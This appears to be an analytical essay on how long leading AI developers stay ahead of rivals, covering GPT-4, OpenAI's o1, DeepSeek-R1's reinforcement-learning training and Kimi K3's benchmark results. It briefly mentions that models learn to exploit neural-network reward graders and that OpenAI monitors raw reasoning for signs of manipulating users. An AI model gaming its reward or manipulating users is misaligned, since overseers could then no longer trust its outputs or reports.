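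Other developers were well behind OpenAI for most of 2023. Anthropic's best model that year, Claude 2, came out in July and scored 119.36 on the ECI, 6.5 points below GPT-4 and about a point above GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI's previous generation. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.73 in December. According to Epoch AI, ECI scores mean nothing on their own, but equal differences should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a 6.5-point gap equals between five and six months of progress. Anthropic took almost eight months after Claude 2 to release a model better than GPT-4.

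The figure of 352 days depends on a margin of one point. Epoch's uncertainty range is about 121 to 133 for GPT-4 and about 124 to 132 for Claude 3 Opus, so it is unclear which model was better. Epoch counts any rise in the central estimate as a change of leader, and it notes that several leads would be longer if only statistically significant changes counted. The first leading model whose whole range lies above GPT-4's is OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4. Requiring ranges that don't overlap is a stricter test than necessary, but it shows how little the leading models of early 2024 improved on GPT-4.

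GPT-4 may have lost its lead earlier than the index suggests, because Epoch has no ECI value for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch measured 43% for GPT-4 Turbo and 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo may well have overtaken GPT-4 on the index too, in which case GPT-4 led for only about eight months. OpenAI's lead as a company would then have been longer. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.57 on the index, more than Claude 3 Opus. If the November version was equally good, OpenAI led without a break for fifteen months, until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

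### What OpenAI did with its lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, training ended in August 2022, and the company then evaluated the model, attacked it to find weaknesses, and improved both the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4* (2023), gives six months for making the model "safer and more aligned". The LifeArchitect website's reference page, *GPT-4*, quotes the company as giving eight months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". The three figures probably describe much the same period, with different starting points and rounding.

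GPT-4's public lead over Claude 3 Opus was eleven and a half months. OpenAI's internal lead also depends on how long each company held back its finished model. OpenAI waited about seven months. If Anthropic released its model the day it was finished, OpenAI's internal lead was between eighteen and nineteen months. If Anthropic also waited seven months, the internal lead was the same as the public one. Anthropic's delay is unknown, so the real figure could lie anywhere between the two.

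The upper end is probably too high, because the model OpenAI had in August 2022 was different from the one it sold in March 2023. "Finished training" most likely refers to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a model with only pre-training is hard to use. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-4 on human feedback. An early version ran Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, and its hostile replies to some users suggest that a well-behaved GPT-4 did not exist in 2022.

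It is also hard to say how much of the delay was for safety. Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, and a project that cut corners on safety would still have had to do the ease-of-use work. OpenAI reported that, on its own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. But GPT-3.5 was an older, weaker model, so measuring what the six months achieved would require comparing GPT-4 before and after them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters that part of the gain in accuracy seemed to come from the model's size and the amount of pre-training data, which were unrelated to the safety work.

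Still, OpenAI spent time on testing while it was ahead, and it kept first place despite the delay. OpenAI said it waited partly because of the danger of speeding up a race between developers. It had asked forecasters how the launch might affect that race, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it down. OpenAI released the model without the further delay. It is unclear whether the forecasters' advice had already moved the date.

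OpenAI also tried to keep its methods secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, and cites both competition and safety as reasons. In 2017, Yudkowsky had listed closed research as one requirement of an adequate project. Secrecy may have slowed OpenAI's rivals, but they still reached GPT-4's level within a year or so.

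OpenAI spent the year after GPT-4's release mostly extending the model. It added image input in September 2023 and released GPT-4 Turbo in November. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores 128.78, so OpenAI's best public model gained only three points in fourteen months. GPT-4 therefore stayed in front for so long because progress was slow at OpenAI as well as at its rivals, since a better OpenAI model would also have displaced it.

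### When others reached GPT-4's level

Five developers outside OpenAI passed GPT-4's score between February and September 2024.

| Developer | Model | Version date | ECI | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.86 | 11.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 127.12 | 14 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 23 July 2024 | 128.99 | 16 |
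| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 (open-weight) | 24 July 2024 | 127.49 | 16 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B (open-weight) | 19 September 2024 | 129.08 | 18 |

Google may have got there earlier. It presented the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, two weeks before the date of Claude 3 Opus, but Epoch has no score for that version.

Llama 3.1 405B came out sixteen months after GPT-4 and was the first open-weight model to match it. The next day, the French company Mistral published the weights of another model that matched GPT-4, under a licence that forbade commercial use.

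Meta took sixteen months to match GPT-4, much longer than the average open-weight lag of three or four months. That average is measured differently, from the release of the earliest leading model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 33 days earlier, so Meta's lag by this measure was about one month. Llama 3.1 405B had passed GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in a single release. The frontier had risen only 4.2 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a developer that had reached GPT-4's level needed little more progress to come close to the best model.

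The date when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 is less clear. Epoch AI's comparison of countries puts it in May 2024. But in the scores Epoch published in July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, is still half a point below GPT-4, and only Qwen2.5-72B, from September, is clearly above it. Alibaba used roughly a third of the computation that Epoch estimates GPT-4's training took.

The length of the lead also depends on which version of GPT-4 a follower has to match. The June 2023 version scores 121.73, four points less than the original. Meta's Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, beats that version with 122.47, so the first open-weight match could come three months sooner. GPQA Diamond gives even earlier dates, but it is a poor test for models of this generation because random guessing would score about 25% and GPT-4's 33% has a standard error of more than three points. Claude 2 scored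 35% in July 2023, but that alone doesn't show that Anthropic had caught up with GPT-4 in four months.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI counts seventeen models that held first place in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, beginning with Claude 3 Opus. The median time in first place was about seven weeks. The longest was o1's, followed by o1-mini's 96 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84 and GPT-5's 61.

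First place changed hands twice within a month in late 2025. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.43 points, three more than OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI retook the lead on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.72. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.29. It was still first at the end of June, although Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, came within 0.3 points.

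The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", which makes the lead among companies sound less stable than it was. Many of those changes were a company replacing its own model, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point. In order of release, Epoch's scores show first place passing from one company to another only about eight times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held first place for three unbroken periods of more than six months each, from September 2024 to March 2025, from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 to at least the end of June 2026.

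More frequent releases also help explain why later models led for weeks, while GPT-4 led for a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading score rose by 34 points in sixteen steps, about two points each, and a new model took the lead every 49 days on average. The frontier moved much faster than in 2023, in smaller and more frequent jumps. A company that releases a small improvement every two months replaces its own leading model well before a year has passed, even if no rival gets close.

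In September 2026, the ranking of the top models depended on the subject. Alexander Barry and Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 led Astra in software engineering, 167 to 164. By mid-November, Lee had published no newer overall ranking.

### Losing first place and being caught

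A company that loses first place can regain it with its next release, but no later release can change how long a rival took to match an earlier model. OpenAI held first place for 216 days from April to November 2025, starting with o3, which scored 147.10, and then releasing o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. But xAI matched o3's score after 84 days, when it released Grok 4 on 9 July. OpenAI stayed first for another four months.

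The time a rival takes to reach the same level is a more useful measure for the safety argument than rank, because a company can be first by a fraction of a point.

The answer also depends on whose lead is measured. Suppose that one American company first reaches some level on day t₁, another on day t₂, and the first Chinese developer on day t₃. The first company's lead over its nearest rival is the smaller of t₂ − t₁ and t₃ − t₁, while the American companies' collective lead over China is t₃ − t₁. One company's lead can never be longer than the group's, and it has usually been much shorter.

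| Model | Lost first place after | Another company reached its level after | A Chinese developer reached its level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 352 days | 352 days (Anthropic) | about 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 84 days | 84 days (OpenAI) | 6 months (DeepSeek-V3) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 61 days, to GPT-5 Pro | 103 days (Google) | 8 months (GLM-5.1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 23 days | 23 days (OpenAI) | over 6 months (Qwen3.7-Max was 0.2 points short in May 2026) |

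Another company took almost a year to catch up with GPT-4 but only about three weeks to catch up with Gemini 3 Pro, while the time a Chinese developer took fell by roughly half. GPT-4 is probably an unusual starting point, because 2023 was the only year in which one company was so far ahead of all the others. The American companies have at times been months ahead of developers elsewhere, even when none of them was more than a few weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor.

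Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI compete with each other as well as with Chinese developers. A safe project among them could use the group's lead of six or eight months only if the other American companies also held back, or were made to. Otherwise its lead would be the weeks shown in the third column, and an American rival would overtake it long before a foreign one.

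## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Its gains came from a new training method, so it is a good test of whether a new method gives a company a lasting lead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The post does not give the algorithm, reward rule, dataset or computing budget.

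OpenAI also showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, citing competitive advantage and safety. It wanted to be able to check the raw reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That works only if nobody has trained the reasoning to look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users reasoning without such training.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. It published the weights, and Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described the training in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, with a long supplement.

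### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only learned to predict text. It then ran the same cycle 10,400 times:

1. The model gets 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts at each question, reasoning first and giving a final answer at the end.
3. A program marks each attempt, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against test cases.
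4. Training makes the better attempts at each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek gave its model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all*. It added a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in a set format, but did not grade the reasoning itself. DeepSeek also did not use a neural network to judge answers to these questions, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

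For the fourth step, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std,

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards for the question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, none is better than the average and the question teaches the model nothing. The questions therefore have to be hard but within reach. The usual algorithm before GRPO also trains a second model, normally about as large as the first, to predict rewards, and GRPO saves that expense.

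The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, though no one asked for longer answers, and it began to check its own work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which at first lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. The score rose to 79.8% after another round of reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary tasks, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Ordinary tasks have no answer key, so in that last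 round DeepSeek had to use a neural network to score the answers. It did this only for the final 400 steps, because doing it for longer led the model to exploit the scoring network.

R1's reasoning training was cheap for a company that already had the base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* supplement, gives a total of 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The two main runs together used 512 processors for less than twelve days. The total excludes the base model, which cost far more, and earlier experiments on a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and that R1's total was 4.0 × 10²⁴, so the reasoning stage added less than a fifth.

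The 130 days between the two releases may not be how long DeepSeek needed to copy the method. Researchers who later worked on R1 had already proposed GRPO in 2024, so DeepSeek had part of the method before it built R1. But every rival could also learn from OpenAI's announcement that this kind of training worked and kept improving with more computing power. That probably made it easier to decide to invest in it, even though OpenAI had kept the details secret.

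The details were also public after January 2025. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among people working on reinforcement learning for language models. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

### How close R1 came

OpenAI reported the o1-preview scores below. DeepSeek ran its own tests of R1 but took o1's scores from official reports, because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

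| Test | o1-preview (September 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | R1 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
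| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check every answer. It was well behind on code editing and factual recall. DeepSeek attributed the weaker software results to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, and expected the next version to do better. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored below even o1-preview. The Codeforces ratings for o1-preview and R1 are only roughly comparable because the two companies simulated the contests differently.

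DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 might be contaminated. Arena's ranking is harder to contaminate because it is based on human votes. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model when the ranking was corrected for style.

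R1 did worse on WeirdML, a test that few developers train for, in which a model has to write code that solves 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The test's developers ran most of the major models since 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports their finding that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but "did not actually catch up" with the closed ones. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 also fell short of o1. Eleven months after o1-preview, the best Chinese open models had roughly drawn level with DeepSeek but had not reached the closed reasoning models. The developers called their conclusions tentative because they had so little data.

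The same team's *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, its method may overstate the gap by giving closed models too much credit for being first, because the first model to pass a given score has often been lucky on that test, and evaluators tend to run more closed models than open ones.

Without an added filter, R1 compared less well with o1 on safety than on mathematics. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, DeepSeek rated 35% of the unfiltered model's answers as safe, compared with 84% for o1. With the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, R1's score rose to 89%. This is the fairer comparison, because o1's score includes OpenAI's filters. DeepSeek attributed much of the unfiltered model's poor result to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. But anyone who downloads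 R1 gets the unfiltered model and must add their own filter.

### Matching o1-preview and matching o1

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but R1's scores look most like those of the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, only five or six weeks before R1. Describing R1 as o1 four months later, as people often do, confuses the two OpenAI models. However, OpenAI had published scores for an unfinished o1 alongside o1-preview in September, including 74.4% on AIME, so it already had most of the full o1's mathematical ability when it announced the method. In mathematics, R1 was therefore four months behind OpenAI's first demonstration and little more than one month behind the full o1's public release.

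On Epoch's index, R1 scores about four points above o1-preview and three below o1. In the edition with data to December 2025, whose scores differ slightly from those in later editions, o1-preview has 135.25 points, R1 139.33 and o1 142.28. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the gap between R1 and o1 equals about two and a half months.

| OpenAI's model | Public release | Chinese model that reached its level | Months after release |
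|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 (version Epoch tested) | R1's May 2025 update, half a point short | 5.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, three points ahead | 7.2 |

DeepSeek may have reached o1-preview's level even earlier. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V3 136.51 points, but that score combines the December 2024 version with a March 2025 update, so it is unclear how good the original version was.

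American rivals caught up with o1 faster than Chinese developers did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of it after 69 days, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it after 98. At o1's level, the new method kept OpenAI ahead of its nearest competitors for two or three months and ahead of Chinese developers for five to seven.

### The wait for o3

OpenAI showed o3, the next model in the series after o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it on 16 April 2025. In the same edition of the index, o3 scored 146.76 points, 7.4 more than R1. OpenAI had therefore already demonstrated a considerably better model when R1 appeared, although the version it released may have differed from the one it showed.

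By December 2025, eight months after o3's release, no Chinese or open-weight model had passed it. The closest were Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, which has open weights, and Qwen3-Max, both about 1.5 points behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was clearly ahead of o3 in April 2026, so Chinese and open-weight developers took between eight and twelve months to pass o3 after its release, or between twelve and sixteen months after OpenAI first showed it.

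A looser rule gives a much shorter lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out in July 2025, 100 days after o3, and the two models' uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. It would probably have passed the 5% test that Epoch uses for its 2026 open-weight series. The lag for o3 is therefore about three months if a follower has to be plausibly as good, or most of a year if it has to be measurably as good.

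DeepSeek's lag changed even more over the year. Here, a DeepSeek model counts as matching any frontier model within one point of it, and the lag is the time since the release of the most recent frontier model DeepSeek had matched.

| Date | DeepSeek's best model | ECI | Latest frontier model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | 139.33 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4.3 months |
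| 27 May 2025 | R1 | 139.33 | o1-mini | 8.4 months |
| 28 May 2025 | R1, May update | 141.75 | o1 (December 2024) | 5.3 months |
| 28 September 2025 | R1, May update | 141.75 | o1 | 9.4 months |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 144.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 6.2 months |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 144.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2 months |

R1 was four months behind when journalists and investors were paying attention to it, and more than eight months behind by late May, because DeepSeek had released nothing stronger in between. DeepSeek's lag on release days also grew, from 4.3 months in January to 6.2 in September, because it gained about five points while the frontier gained more. Other Chinese companies filled part of the gap. Alibaba's July model was four months behind on its release day.

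R1's first row fits the shortest gap in Epoch's range of 4 to 14 months for China. Counting from the day before o1's release, the last day on which R1 would have led the index, puts R1 only about a month behind.

### The claims of January 2025

In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek claimed "performance comparable to OpenAI-o1-1217 on reasoning tasks", referring to the 17 December version of o1. The claim did not cover the whole gap between the two companies. It held up well on public tests of mathematics and programming, but was less accurate for science questions, where R1 was four points behind, and results on WeirdML contradict it. The abstract of the revised paper no longer compares R1 with o1.

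Epoch's Ege Erdil argued on 31 January 2025 that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's findings. "Rivalled" was fair, since R1 was three points behind o1 on Epoch's later index. But both comparisons used the best model OpenAI was selling, and OpenAI had already shown o3. Judging by them alone, a reader would have expected Chinese developers to match o3 within weeks of its release, but by Epoch's stricter count they took at least eight months.

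## Kimi K3 and the Chinese gap in late 2026

A year and a half after R1, another Chinese model set off the same debate. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, which made it the largest open-weight model to date. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) included a warning that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by stating flatly that the lead was gone.

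### The evidence that China had caught up

K3 entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, according to *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, had 56, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model a month before K3, had 51. GDPval-AA rates models by comparing pairs of them on professional tasks. K3's rating was 1,668 and Fable 5's was 1,760, so K3 would win about 37% of comparisons between them.

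K3 went straight to first place in Arena's ranking for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5 and Sol. It had a preliminary rating of 1,679 and led in six of seven categories, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. No Chinese model had topped Arena's coding leaderboard before, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports. K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. Axios relied mainly on Arena's votes, which are good evidence that people liked K3's web pages but weak evidence about its ability in mathematics or research.

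Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional view that the best Chinese models lag by six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes him as saying the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

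On the Artificial Analysis index, Fedasiuk was right. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days old when K3 came out, so scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But both Fedasiuk and Axios compared this lag with older, longer estimates from other methods. Axios cited CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in April, while on the Artificial Analysis index V4 Pro had been only about two months behind.

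| Method | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| CAISI | 8 months | 6 months | – |
| ECI (preliminary) | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The lag on the Artificial Analysis index therefore fell by about a month at most between April and July. Most of the apparent drop from eight months to a few weeks came from switching methods.

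### Estimates of a remaining lag

Moonshot said that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and Sol, a weaker claim than some of its admirers made. It published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks test vision or work as an agent, in which a model carries out a series of actions with tools. None of the 35 tests biology, chemistry or hacking, and hardly any test serious mathematics.

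Mathematics was one of K3's weak points. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, K3's first results were below those of the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 combined the early results from Epoch and Moonshot into an unofficial ECI score of 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The score's 90% range is 153.9 to 158.2, a width equal to almost four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a lag of "weeks" on this index, but not to distinguish a four-month lag from a six-month one.

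In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said he thought K3 was a very good model and expected it to become the strongest open one. But he put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He reasoned that the gap was more than three months because K3 seemed clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. He also noted that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models.

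Mowshowitz lengthened the estimate because he thought benchmarks overstated K3's abilities. Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than Fable 5 or Sol did in similar tests. He also thought K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, than in pre-training. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put K3's pre-training about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which would make it about eight months behind. These are judgments by experienced observers who had used K3 for a few days at most, and Mowshowitz said he was more uncertain than usual.

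Opinion among people who tried K3 cooled within a week. On 24 July, the early technical verdict was "meh", according to Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, partly because K3 used so many tokens. A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the firm's own mix of agent benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to public benchmarks, which developers can imitate in training.

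### What CAISI found

CAISI has not tested K3 as thoroughly as it tested V4 Pro. Its only published assessment of K3 appears to be a preliminary one with UK AISI from 23 July, which covers only hacking and found K3 well behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from 8 July, is the closest substitute for a fuller assessment of K3. It judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was six months behind.

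Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI disagreed because the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished PortBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | 75% | 74% | 80% | 79% |
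| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98% | 96% | 96% | 99% |

CAISI's scores are weak evidence that the Chinese lag shrank from eight months to six between April and June. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within about two points of each other on all seven of its tests in software, science and mathematics, and the differences are small enough to be noise. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only in hacking. CAISI had also changed its tests, leaving out ARC-AGI-2, which had counted heavily against V4 Pro, and adding a second hacking test. Six months may be a fair estimate of GLM-5.2's lag, but it doesn't show that the gap narrowed by two months.

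SemiAnalysis, using different benchmarks, also found that GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2 in six months. Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since 2022 into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first leading closed model falls by about half with each new era. On their tests, DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 needed 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. But the trend covers only three eras, and the analysts chose both the eras and the benchmarks. Also, by the time a follower matches an era's first model, that model is no longer the best.

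### How release dates move the gap

Developers improve their systems continuously but release them in steps, so the gap between released models changes from week to week even if the gap between the developers doesn't. Mowshowitz writes that China looks one day further behind each day without a new Chinese model, and seems to be catching up with each release. He lists ten Chinese or American releases between R1 and K3 that revived the story.

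A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the leader and the follower improve at the same steady speed, the follower is L months behind, and each releases a model on the day it is finished. If the follower's best model is f months old and the leader's is l months old, the difference between them is worth

apparent gap = L + f − l

months of progress. The gap looks smallest when a new follower's model meets an old leader, and largest just after the leader's next release.

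Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before that. Moonshot replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after 99 days. The table applies these actual release intervals to a follower that always stays six months behind.

| Moment | Age of leader's model | Age of follower's model | Apparent gap |
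|---|---|---|---|
| Follower has just released, leader is about to | 1.7 months | 0 | 4.3 months |
| Both have just released | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Leader has just released, follower is about to | 0 | 3.3 months | 9.3 months |

The same six-month gap can therefore look like four months or nine. The apparent gap varies less for China as a whole than for Moonshot alone, because many other Chinese companies release models between Moonshot's. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 in August.

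R1 came out at a favourable moment, about six and a half weeks after the full o1, when the stronger o3 had been announced but was not yet on sale. K3's timing was similar, though its rival Sol had been out for only seven days. Fable 5 had been out for 37, so the rivals' release dates alone could make the gap look at most about five weeks smaller than it was.

However, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a model about as capable as Fable 5, since 24 February, before Fable 5's release and 142 days before K3's. Even if K3 had equalled Fable 5 on every test, Moonshot would have reached that level almost five months after Anthropic, assuming that the February version was as good as the later one and that Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready. scaling01 thinks K3 seemed to catch up mainly because American companies were holding back their strongest models, and suspected that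 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training by July. Nobody outside the companies could confirm that, but both models were on sale by September.

### From third place to ninth and back

The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reported that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The six-place drop makes the decline look larger than it was, because the index ranks models rather than companies, and OpenAI alone had three versions of GPT-5.6 above 50 points in July. The top three models that month were also only three points apart, so small improvements by several rivals were enough to push K3 down the list.

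Moonshot regained ground in October with K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more post-training. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored 55 and took fourth place, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On GDPval-AA it was 20 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it would win about 47% of comparisons between the two.

| Date in 2026 | Moonshot's best model | Rank | Score | Leader's score |
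|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Kimi K3 | 3rd | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Mid-September | Kimi K3 | 9th | – | – |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4th | 55 | – |
| Late November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 47 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The scores in this table come from at least three versions of the index. K3 scored 57 in July but 44 on the version used for K3.1 Pro in October. K3.1 Pro's score of 55 is therefore two points below K3's July score, even though K3.1 Pro did 11 points better than K3 on the same tests.

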